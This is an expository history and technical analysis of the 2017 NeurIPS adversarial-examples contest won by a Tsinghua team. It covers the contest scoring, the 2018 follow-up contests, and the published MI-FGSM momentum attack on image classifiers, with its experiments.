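# How winning the 2017 NeurIPS adversarial contest shaped robustness research at Tsinghua

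## Adversarial examples, the 2017 contest and the Tsinghua team

In the 2017 contest, teams competed to attack and defend image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, organised it for that year's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then abbreviated NIPS, now NeurIPS). A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing took first place in all three tracks. In the years that followed, the team's home group published attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, built benchmarks of how well classifiers resist attack, and tested commercial products. RealAI, an AI security company, was founded in July 2018 with backing from Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Although all of this followed the win, it is hard to determine how much of it resulted from the win.

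### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company whose engineers entered the 2017 contest, illustrates the idea on its blog with a well-known pair of pictures. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After the attacker adds a little noise, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with very high confidence.

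A digital image stores each pixel as three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. "Slightly" usually means that no value changes by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε. In symbols, the original image $x$ and the altered image $x^{adv}$ must satisfy $\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the left side is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The rule doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker normally changes nearly all of them.

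A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and knows its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), an account of the contest by its organisers and leading entrants, divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker may query the target, meaning feed it inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can use those outputs to train a copy of the target and then attack the copy. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which describes the Tsinghua team's winning attack, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) considered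 this impractical for large image models because it takes an enormous number of queries and needs the target's full confidence scores.

An attacker who cannot query the target model has to rely on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. The attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a model they do have access to. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. Kurakin and colleagues report that it works anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the time, depending on the two models and the data. Attacking several surrogates at once can improve the odds, on the reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model.

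The simplest way to make an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true label, and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for every value in the image, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the sign and moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the budget could increase it more. In a deep network the loss is not linear, and the linear approximation can be poor over a step as large as ε.

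The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

The step size is α, and clipping keeps each value within ε of the original. An attacker who plans $T$ steps can also set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, so that the total change never exceeds ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step makes that label more likely.

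I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM against a model the attacker holds, but usually weaker against other models. Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception v3, a standard image classifier. The FGSM examples fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and a different model, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. The I-FGSM examples fooled Inception v3 100% of the time and Inception v4 22.8% of the time. They explain that one large step "underfits" the surrogate, while many greedy small steps "overfit" it and produce examples that work well against that model but are not especially effective against others. The team's winning attack, MI-FGSM, was an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

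The most popular defense was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as finding the model $h$ with the lowest average loss under the worst permitted change to each image, $\min_h \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x'), y)\right]$. Finding the true worst case is infeasible for a large network, so in practice a fast attack such as FGSM stands in for it. But the attack uses the gradients of the model being trained, so training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the model robust. The loss becomes sharply curved around each image, and a one-step attack then changes the image in an ineffective direction, even though other small changes would still fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues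 found this in an Inception v3 model adversarially trained with one-step attacks. It misclassified 26.6% of the one-step examples made on the model itself, and between 35.2% and 36.3% of those made on four other models, so an attacker did better without the model's weights than with them. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients are unaffected by the training.

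### The contest

Kurakin and colleagues wanted a contest because defences are hard to judge. A researcher who proposes a defence tends to choose the attacks that test it, so a good result may only mean that the tests left out an attack that would have beaten it. In a contest, other people build the attacks and want them to work. The organisers thought this was far closer to a real security problem than a defender's own tests, though not as good as a mathematical proof of robustness.

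According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference ran competitions for the first time that year and accepted five of 23 proposals. The adversarial contest offered the chance of a talk or poster at the conference in December but no prize money, while two of the other four competitions advertised prizes of $10,000 or more. Its final round still drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The entry from Preferred Networks began as a side project, but by the end the engineers were spending almost all their working hours on it.

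Each type of entry had its own track. An attack program received clean images, along with target labels in the targeted track, and had to return altered ones. A defence program had to label the altered images. Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, which also hosted the leaderboard. The organisers then ran the programs on 100 cloud machines, testing every attack against every defence.

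The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset but fitted the categories of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train most image classifiers at the time. Entrants could therefore start from existing classifiers but could not tune their programs to familiar test pictures. The organisers labelled the images with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

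Programs processed the images in batches of 100 and had at most 500 seconds per batch, or an average of five seconds per image. This constrained iterative attacks, which must compute a new gradient for every surrogate at every step. Programs scored nothing for images they did not finish in time. The organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch and passed the value to the attack. If an attack's changes exceeded ε, the organisers trimmed its images back to that limit.

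Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it on 4 July. Teams could test their programs against other teams' entries in optional development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September. Final entries were due on 1 October, and only the final round counted towards the ranking.

Entrants had no access to rivals' final models, and an attack program could not query the defences it would face, so on paper this was the strictest kind of black-box contest. But the model that won the first round of the defence track was released publicly after that round, and most of the top submissions in the final round built on it. It came from Tramèr and his co-authors, who included two of the contest's three organisers, Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow. Anyone writing an attack could download it and use it as a surrogate. The Tsinghua team used it as one of the eight models on which their non-targeted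 attack computed its gradients, so they had a model closely related to many of the defences they faced.

### The team

Kurakin and colleagues list six members of the winning team: Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. They entered as TSAIL, the name of Zhu's machine learning group, but the members came from two groups in Tsinghua's computer science department. Zhu, a professor there, has a background in statistical machine learning, according to his Tsinghua University biography.

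Dong and Pang belonged to Zhu's group, and both were just starting their research careers. Dong's personal page, hosted by Tsinghua University, dates the bachelor's degree to July 2017, the month the contest opened, and the doctorate to January 2022. Pang also finished a first degree in 2017. A year later, the security contest GeekPwn described both as PhD students in the TSAIL group, with Zhu as their instructor.

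Liao and Liang had been working with Hu on detecting lung cancer in CT scans. *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules Using the 3D Deep Leaky Noisy-or* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which they wrote with Hu, describes their system. The system had come first among 1,972 teams in the Data Science Bowl, another Kaggle contest, and Booz Allen Hamilton's *Nearly 10,000 global problem solvers yield winning formulas* (2017) names Liao and a colleague, Zhe Li, as the winners. The lung paper lists Liao in Tsinghua's School of Medicine and Liang in computer science with Hu. Liao was probably also a student, since the attack paper gives Liao an email address in the same form as Dong's and Pang's, and the senior authors' addresses have a different form. The papers do not state Liang's position.

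Dong's page names only Dong, Liao and Pang as the winning team, and *Competition I*, the programme entry for the conference session (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), lists the same three as speakers on both the winning attack and the winning defence. As a record of who did the work, this list is almost certainly incomplete, because it omits Liang, who shares first authorship with Liao on the defence paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). The attack paper also names Jianguo Li of Intel Labs China and Hang Su of Tsinghua, neither of whom is on the organisers' list. Su became a regular co-author of the group's later work on robustness.

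### How influence could show itself

There is only indirect evidence on whether winning the 2017 contest directed the group's later work on black-box transfer attacks, benchmarks and commercial testing, or whether the group would have done much the same without winning. Four signs are worth looking for.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. It counts in favour of influence if the group turned to adversarial examples only after October 2017, and against it if the work was already under way. But timing is weak evidence for this team because Dong and Pang began their doctorates in the same season as the contest, so almost all their publications came after it, whether or not it influenced them. A change of direction by Zhu, Hu or Su, who already had established research programmes, would be stronger evidence.

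A more concrete sign of influence is the reuse of the contest's methods and test sets. Later papers might build on MI-FGSM or on HGD, the denoiser that won the defence track. They might also reuse the contest's images, or keep its values of ε and its ban on queries. Any of these would tie the later work directly to the contest, but would not separate the effect of winning from the effect of taking part, because a team that came fifth would also have had working code and a set of test images.

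If participants say that the contest led them to a project, their account deserves some weight because it is the only direct evidence of their motives. It deserves less weight when it comes from a company's publicity, since a firm that sells security testing has good reason to mention a trophy even if the trophy had nothing to do with its products.

The last sign is what comparable groups did without a win. Preferred Networks, which finished fourth in the non-targeted track, called adversarial examples "a very hot research topic" in its account of the contest, and in such an active field many laboratories would have moved towards transfer attacks and benchmarks anyway. If the runners-up, or groups that never entered, followed much the same path as Tsinghua over the next few years, the win explains little of that path. If Tsinghua's path was unusual, the win is a more likely explanation, though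 differences in funding, staff and access to industry could also account for it.

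## What the contest scores measured

The 2017 contest ranked every entry by an average. A defence earned one point for each altered image it labelled correctly. A non-targeted attack earned a point each time a defence got an image wrong, and a targeted attack only when the defence gave the label chosen in advance. Kurakin and colleagues then divided the points by the largest number available, so that every score lay between 0 and 1:

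$$\text{non-targeted attack } a:\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\bigl(1-p(a,d)\bigr)$$

$$\text{targeted attack } a:\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}q(a,d)$$

$$\text{defence } d:\quad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}p(a,d)$$

Here $p(a,d)$ is the share of images that defence $d$ labels correctly after attack $a$ has altered them, and $q(a,d)$ is the share that $d$ gives the target label. $D$ is the set of defences, and $A$ is the set of targeted and non-targeted attacks. The organisers excluded from these sets any program that failed on some images, so that no team gained or lost from a rival's crash. The point totals imply that they counted 105 of the 107 defences and 145 of the 156 attacks (91 non-targeted and 65 targeted).

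After the contest the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which had no effect on the ranking. For a defence, it is the accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most. For a non-targeted attack, it is the success rate against the defence that resisted it best:

$$\text{defence } d:\ \min_{a\in A}\,p(a,d)\qquad \text{non-targeted attack } a:\ \min_{d\in D}\,\bigl(1-p(a,d)\bigr)$$

The table gives both scores for the top five entries in each track, for the best sample program the organisers supplied as a baseline, and for the defence with the highest worst-case score.

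| Track | Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1 | TSAIL | 0.953 | 11.8% |
| | 2 | iyswim | 0.924 | 25.2% |
| | 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.915 | 26.7% |
| | 4 | erko | 0.912 | 29.2% |
| | 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.911 | 6.8% |
| | 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.872 | 53.6% |
| | 56 | Baseline | 0.773 | 1.9% |
| Non-targeted attack | 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 13.6% |
| | 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 34.1% |
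| | 3 | Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 27.2% |
| | 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 13.5% |
| | 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 33.2% |
| | 44 | Baseline | 0.346 | 1.7% |
| Targeted attack | 1 | TSAIL | 0.402 | 0% |
| | 2 | Sangxia | 0.369 | 0% |
| | 3 | FatFingers | 0.368 | 0% |
| | 4 | Anil Thomas | 0.365 | 0% |
| | 5 | WNP | 0.348 | 0% |
| | 24 | Baseline | 0.200 | 0% |

The Tsinghua team won two of the tracks comfortably on average score. Its defence mislabelled 4.7% of the altered images, about two-fifths fewer than the runner-up's 7.6%. In the targeted track, the team led by 3.3 percentage points, while less than half a point separated second place from fourth.

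The non-targeted track was much closer. Out of a possible 525,000 points, the team finished 2,514 ahead of Sangxia Huang, a solo entrant from Sony Mobile. A lead that small depended on which defences other people submitted. The defence that best resisted the Tsinghua attack was fooled by 13.6% of its images. Huang's attack fooled every defence at least 34.1% of the time, so it must have scored at least 1,024 points more against that defence. Huang would have won with three more defences like it. The defence result depended less on the other entries. By the same arithmetic, it could take as many as 33 extra copies of the Tsinghua defence's most damaging attack to put iyswim ahead.

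### The average and the worst case

The two scores can rank the same defences differently. Suppose two defences are each tested against the same ten attacks. Defence A classifies 98% of images correctly against nine of the attacks and 12% against the tenth. Defence B classifies 80% correctly against the nine and 54% against the tenth. A wins the contest because its average is 89.4% and B's is 77.4%, but B has the better worst-case score, 54% to 12%. The ranking by average also depends on how many of the attacks are like the tenth. If three of the ten were, the defences would tie at 72.2%, and if four were, B would lead.

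In the actual contest, the winning defence labelled 592 of 5,000 images correctly against its hardest opponent. Rafael Moraes's entry, which ranked 24th, labelled at least 2,679 correctly against every opponent.

An attacker who wants a particular system to fail will use the attack that works, rather than pick one at random from a pool of 145 that includes weak ones. Against such an attacker, the winning defence's relevant score is 11.8%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded more hopefully from the averages that practical systems may be able to become reasonably robust to black-box attacks. They also acknowledged that a model with a high average is still vulnerable to anyone who finds the right adversarial examples. This second point seems more important, since someone in this contest had already found them.

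Moraes's defence may still not have been the truly robust one, because a worst-case score covers only the attacks that people submitted, and a stronger attack could lower it. Most attackers aimed at a few well-known models, so an unusual defence could have scored well simply because nobody had prepared for it. Kurakin and colleagues describe the methods of several high-placed teams but not Moraes's, so it is hard to tell whether the defence was robust or just unfamiliar to attackers.

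A still stricter rule gives a defence credit for an image only if it labels every attacker's version correctly. This "all-or-nothing" score can never exceed the worst-case score. If one attack fools a defence on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the worst-case score is 50% and the all-or-nothing score is zero. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the rule to the Tsinghua defence, using five of the strongest attacks from the 2017 contest. The defence scored 0.04% against all five attacks and 13.4% when two were removed. Xie and colleagues were preparing for a 2018 contest with ε = 32, twice the 2017 maximum, so a larger budget may explain part of the drop.

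### How unknown the targets were

Under the rules, attackers could not see the defences, but a well-informed entrant could guess much of what was in them. Most teams lacked the compute for adversarial training on ImageNet, so they added a preprocessing step to a public model, most often the one Tramèr and colleagues had released.

The second-placed defence, iyswim, added a random resizing and padding step before this model and averaged the model's outputs over 30 random variants of each image. The fourth-placed defence, erko, applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, and passed the result to several public adversarially trained models. According to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), the Tsinghua defence used four models, each with its own denoiser, and two of the four were public models from Tramèr and colleagues.

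The attackers used the same models as surrogates. Huang's set of seven included the released model. Preferred Networks engineers, competing as iwiwi, trained their attack on eight models, all available online, and also fed it gradients from the released one. According to Sharma and colleagues, the Tsinghua team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. The organisers' best baseline defence was the released model with nothing added. It scored 0.773 on average but only 1.9% in the worst case, which is unsurprising because every attacker could download it.

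Non-targeted attacks nevertheless worked on models that the attacker had not used. Before the deadline, Huang tested an attack with ε = 16, keeping some classifiers out of the surrogate set, the group of models used to craft the attack. The attack fooled the released model, which was in the set, 87.4% of the time. Outside the set, it fooled Inception v4, which was undefended, 91.7% of the time and two adversarially trained models 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. Having the target in the set helped against defended models.

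The Tsinghua team reported that its targeted examples did not transfer at all, so in the targeted track it attacked common public models directly instead of trying to fool unknown ones. For ε below 8, it put two-thirds of the weight on the released model and one-third on Inception v3. For larger ε, it used five public models, with eight-elevenths of the weight on the same two. Huang also concluded that a targeted attack did not transfer well. FatFingers, the third-place team, found success rates near zero when it tried targeted examples made on one model against another.

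Sharma and colleagues later found that the winning targeted attack worked on only a narrow range of classifiers. In ten steps, it produced the target label 99.7% of the time on Inception v3 and 87.4% on the released model, both of which were among its surrogates. On NASNet, a newer classifier outside that set, it succeeded 0.12% of the time. It also failed almost completely against the top two defences of 2017, although both contained the released model. The Tsinghua team's defence, which put a denoiser in front of the network, held the attack to 0%, and iyswim's, which randomly resized the image first, held it to 0.05%. Even with 1,000 steps, none of these three rates exceeded 1%. The winning score of 0.402 therefore probably reflects how many entrants had submitted a familiar public model with little protection, more than the attack's ability to steer an unknown classifier.

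### What a tournament can establish

A tournament is good at exposing weak defences, because an attack that fools a defence proves it has a weakness, and anyone with the attack program can reproduce the result. It is poor at certifying strong defences, since a failed attack is little evidence of strength when a better attack may exist.

The 2017 contest also could not test the finished defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because final attacks and defences were due on the same day. The development rounds gave attackers only a rough idea of the final defences, but some still adjusted. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, noted that teams had begun to make smoother adversarial examples, which fooled filtering defences 50% to 60% of the time. No attacker in the contest had the Tsinghua denoiser's weights, and the denoiser failed when other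 researchers later tested it against attacks that used them.

It is hard to tell which parts of an attack earned its score. The Tsinghua entry combined a momentum term with eight surrogates, a hand-set weight for each, and ten steps per image. Huang's attack had no momentum. It applied small random distortions to the image while computing gradients, used a different set of surrogates, and finished half a point behind. Sharma and colleagues thought momentum "seemed to provide the boost" that put the winners ahead. That is plausible, but the two entries differed in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of momentum.

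The winner also depended on the scoring rule. Among non-targeted attacks, TSAIL had the highest average success and Huang had the best worst-case score. A third party re-ranked the entries with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages by the links between them, and put Preferred Networks first. The company's engineers took this as evidence that their attack was especially effective against strong defences. Their attack took a median of 76 seconds per batch of 100 images, against 423 for the Tsinghua attack, because they had trained a network beforehand to produce the changes. The contest gave no credit for speed beyond meeting the 500-second limit.

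### The contests of 2018

Two of the original organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, helped launch a successor, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018), with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. It had live events as well as an online contest.

The first live event took place in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Six teams received images on the spot and altered them so that a randomly matched rival's classifier would give a chosen label, while also defending their own classifiers. TSAIL won, ahead of NorthWestSec and YYZZ, according to an announcement by the organiser, the security company KEEN (2018). A Chinese report, which Alibaba Cloud hosts in a machine translation that garbles several names, adds that the teams could not query each other's models. The Tsinghua students said they had combined momentum with an ensemble of common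 networks, including Inception v4, ResNet and DenseNet. This was their 2017 method, which had not transferred on the targeted task. KEEN gave the placings without scores, so the team may have won with only a few successful attacks. With six teams and a handful of images, the result is weak evidence about the method.

The online contest drew nearly a hundred teams and is more informative. Its rules closely followed those of 2017, but Sharma and colleagues describe two changes. The budget was fixed at ε = 32, and programs had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, about five times as fast as before, although on a better graphics processor. Entrants could build on the previous year's winners, because the 2017 rules had required teams to publish their code.

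Sharma and colleagues first resubmitted the Tsinghua non-targeted attack, cutting its steps from ten to seven to meet the time limit. It placed seventh in a development round. They then turned to the approach that Preferred Networks had used to place fourth in 2017. They took a network already trained to produce changes of up to 16 and doubled its output to use the full budget of 32. In their tests, it fooled the 2017 Tsinghua defence on 100% of images, compared with 69.9% for the seven-step momentum attack. The network attack won the non-targeted track. The new time limit penalised any attack that computes gradients image by image. The comparison therefore shows how quickly a modest rule change could reorder the field, but not that momentum is a poor idea.

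They had no ready-made network for the targeted track, so they improved the Tsinghua attack, mainly by blurring the gradient at each step with a Gaussian filter. With ten steps, blurring alone raised targeted success from 0% to 62.9% against the Tsinghua defence and from 0.05% to 45.3% against iyswim's. They could not explain why it worked so well. Their final entry combined blurring with random resizing and won that track too. This showed that targeted transfer was possible and that it had failed in 2017 because of the methods teams had tried.

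Their defence, which finished third, shows how a contest can reward narrow tricks. The network behind their non-targeted attack tends to make classifiers label any picture "jigsaw puzzle". They therefore programmed the defence to output its second-ranked label whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". In their tests, this raised its accuracy against their own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%. The trick would not help against an attacker who avoided that label.

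TSAIL came third in the non-targeted track, second in the targeted track and second in defence, according to GeekPwn. It also came third at another live event in Shanghai in October. Finishing in the top three of all three tracks in a large field makes it unlikely that the 2017 sweep was luck, though the team no longer finished first. Dong and Pang were still on the team, and Chao Du and Zihao Xiao had joined. Liao, Liang and Hu were not listed, so the students who continued with these contests came from Zhu's side of the original partnership.

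The team that beat TSAIL in defence included Cihang Xie, who had come second with iyswim in 2017. Its defence classified 50.6% of images correctly under the all-or-nothing rule against 48 attackers, about ten percentage points more than the runner-up. Xie and colleagues also used denoising, but they applied it to the network's intermediate features and trained the whole network on examples from a 30-step attack. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. In a white-box test with ε = 16, their adversarially trained network reached 52.5% accuracy without denoising and 55.7% with it, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier result. Training a network of this size took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, which helps to explain why so many entrants in 2017 had settled for putting filters in front of an existing model.

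The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held for NeurIPS 2018, departed further from the 2017 format. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, explain that defending against the general-purpose transfer attacks of 2017 was much simpler than resisting attacks aimed at one's own model. They therefore let each attack query the target up to 1,000 times per image and see the label it gave. Instead of fixing a budget, they measured how small a change was enough to fool the model. For each image they took the smallest successful change that any of the top five attacks had found, and a defence's score was the median of these over all images:

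$$\text{score}(m)=\operatorname{median}_{s}\ \min_{a\in A_5}\ \lVert \hat{s}_a(s,m)-s\rVert_2$$

Here $s$ is an original image, $m$ the model, $A_5$ the top five attacks, and $\hat{s}_a(s,m)$ the altered image that attack $a$ found. A model could no longer make up for failing against a strong attack by doing well against weak ones. The rules also required a model to classify the same image the same way every time, which ruled out iyswim's random resizing in its original form.

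All three winning defences relied on adversarial training. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), whose attack came second in the targeted track, describes denoisers as "notably absent" from the winning models. Brunner and colleagues knew this from correspondence with other entrants, but it is unclear whether teams entered denoisers and lost or had already given up on them. Denoising had won in 2017 but did not reach the top once attackers could probe each model. Brunner and colleagues also saw that the best defences in the earlier contest mostly removed fine-grained noise, so they built their attack from smooth, coarse patterns.

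Dong entered the challenge with Shuyu Cheng and came second in the untargeted track. Their attack began with an adversarial example transferred from a public baseline model, then used its queries to search for smaller changes that still fooled the target. The 2017 rules would have allowed only the first step.

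## How the winning attack works and what experiments show

Researchers can measure how much momentum contributes, which the contest scores could not show, through controlled experiments that change one part of the attack and keep the images, surrogates and ε fixed. Dong and colleagues ran the first such experiments on MI-FGSM, and other groups have repeated and extended them.

### The algorithm

I-FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of the current gradient. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of the gradients and uses the sign of that sum. This technique is called momentum in optimisation, and it goes back to a 1964 paper by Boris Polyak.

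The attack starts from the clean image with a running sum of zero and a step size of $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. It then repeats two updates $T$ times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

In the first update, the attack divides the new gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, so every gradient has the same overall size. It then multiplies the old running sum $g_t$ by the decay factor μ and adds the rescaled gradient. In the second update, it moves every pixel up or down by α, according to the sign of the running sum. Old gradients keep their full weight when μ = 1 and fade when μ is between 0 and 1. If μ = 0, the attack is I-FGSM.

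In a hypothetical attack on a three-pixel image, μ = 1, ε = 16 and there are ten steps, so α = 1.6. The first two normalised gradients are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2, 0.2).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second gradient | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Running sum after two steps | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total change, MI-FGSM | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
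| Total change, I-FGSM | +3.2 | 0 | +3.2 |

The two attacks differ only on the second pixel. I-FGSM moves it up in the first step and back to its starting value in the second. In MI-FGSM the running sum is still slightly positive after the second gradient is added, so the pixel moves up again. It moves as far as the first pixel, although its sum is eleven times smaller, because the update uses only the sum's sign. If μ were below two-thirds, the earlier gradient would be too small to keep the sum positive, and the pixel would move back down.

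The normalisation matters because the size of the gradient varies a lot between steps, as Dong and colleagues noticed. They used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is tiny while the model is confident of the right label and grows as that confidence falls. If the first gradient had been a hundred times smaller and had not been normalised, the sum for the second pixel would have been 0.003 − 0.2, and the pixel would have reversed as in I-FGSM.

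### Attacking several models at once

To attack several surrogates, the team combined their logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. For $K$ surrogates with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the combined scores are

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

The attack converts these scores into probabilities, computes a single loss and follows its gradient. An attacker could instead average the models' probabilities, as earlier researchers had done, or compute each model's loss separately and average the losses.

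Whether the attacker averages losses, probabilities or logits changes how much each surrogate influences the gradient. Suppose there are two labels and two equally weighted surrogates. The first still scores the true label 6 logits above the wrong one, while the second already scores the wrong label 4 logits above the true one. A non-targeted attack should now focus on the first model, since the second is already wrong. But if the attacker averages the losses, the second model gets about 400 times as much weight in the gradient. If the attacker averages probabilities, it gets about seven times as much. Averaging logits weights the two equally, because the derivative of the loss is then the same for both models' logits. Dong and colleagues give a vaguer reason for averaging logits, which is that logits preserve more detail of each model's output.

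In their tests, averaging logits always worked best. With three surrogates and a fourth model as the target, MI-FGSM's success rate was 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points higher with logits than with probabilities, and averaging losses came last. However, Kurakin and colleagues report that the FatFingers team found averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities. The two results are probably compatible, because FatFingers was making targeted attacks. A targeted attack tries to reduce the loss, and the loss is steepest for models that have not yet given the target label, so averaging losses directs the attack towards those models.

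### The settings used in the contest

For the non-targeted track, the team ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 on the combined logits of eight models. Four were ordinary classifiers: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet (ResNet-152 in the team's paper, ResNet-101 in the contest report). Three had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The eighth, an Inception v3 with the older kind of adversarial training, had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

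The targeted entry used a different update, which appears in the contest report but not in the team's paper:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y_{target})}{\operatorname{std}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y_{target})\right)}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\left(\operatorname{round}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The attack divides the gradient by its standard deviation, rounds the running sum to a whole number and limits it to between −2 and 2. A pixel with a sum of 0.3 is unchanged, one with a sum of 1.2 changes by one step, and one with a sum of 5 changes by two. The team's reason was that five possible moves per pixel allow a wider search than the sign rule's two. The attack ran for 40 iterations when ε was below 8 and 20 otherwise, again with μ = 1. Neither account compares the two rules, and the paper's experiments on targeted attacks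 use the sign rule, so they are only indirect evidence about the entry that won the targeted track.

### Success rates

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per category, that all their models classified correctly. They set ε = 16 and μ = 1, and ran ten steps, or twenty for the six-model ensembles. The table shows the share of images that fooled a target model that was not one of the surrogates.

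| Surrogates | Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Three ordinary models | Inception v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Three ordinary models | ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Six models | Adversarially trained Inception v3, first version | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Six models | Adversarially trained Inception v3, second version | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Six models | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 9.9% | 23.3% |

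Momentum roughly doubled the success rate of attacks transferred from a single surrogate. It did not weaken the attack on the surrogate itself, which still misclassified almost every image. Using more surrogates helped about as much. Against Inception v3, I-FGSM with three surrogates reached 72.1%, while MI-FGSM with its best single surrogate reached 69.8%. For two of the other three targets, the success rates of these two approaches were within about a point of each other. The winning entry used both momentum and multiple surrogates.

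The results against adversarially trained models are harder to interpret. Between 59.7% and 76.7% of the images failed to fool the target model, even though the six surrogates always included the other two models trained in the same way. Still, researchers had thought these models resisted black-box attacks, so Dong and colleagues could fairly present the results as evidence of a vulnerability in ensemble adversarial training, then the strongest defence for ImageNet models.

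The last row of the table gives results against the public model that most of the leading contest defences built on. MI-FGSM fooled this model 23.3% of the time when the team left it out of the surrogates. In a later rerun of the team's contest entry, which included the model among its surrogates, the rate was 95.4%, even though most of the images had a smaller ε. Having public access to the model must have helped the attackers a great deal.

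Targeted attacks did much worse. With six surrogates and ε = 48, three times the contest's maximum, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on an unseen ordinary model 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM. Both methods succeeded less than 1% of the time against adversarially trained models.

The team also varied the settings one at a time, making the examples on Inception v3. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success against other models peaked when μ was around 1. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM became steadily worse at fooling other models, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. When they increased ε from 1 to 40, success against ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly for every attack, and fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using momentum can reach a given success rate with a smaller change to the image.

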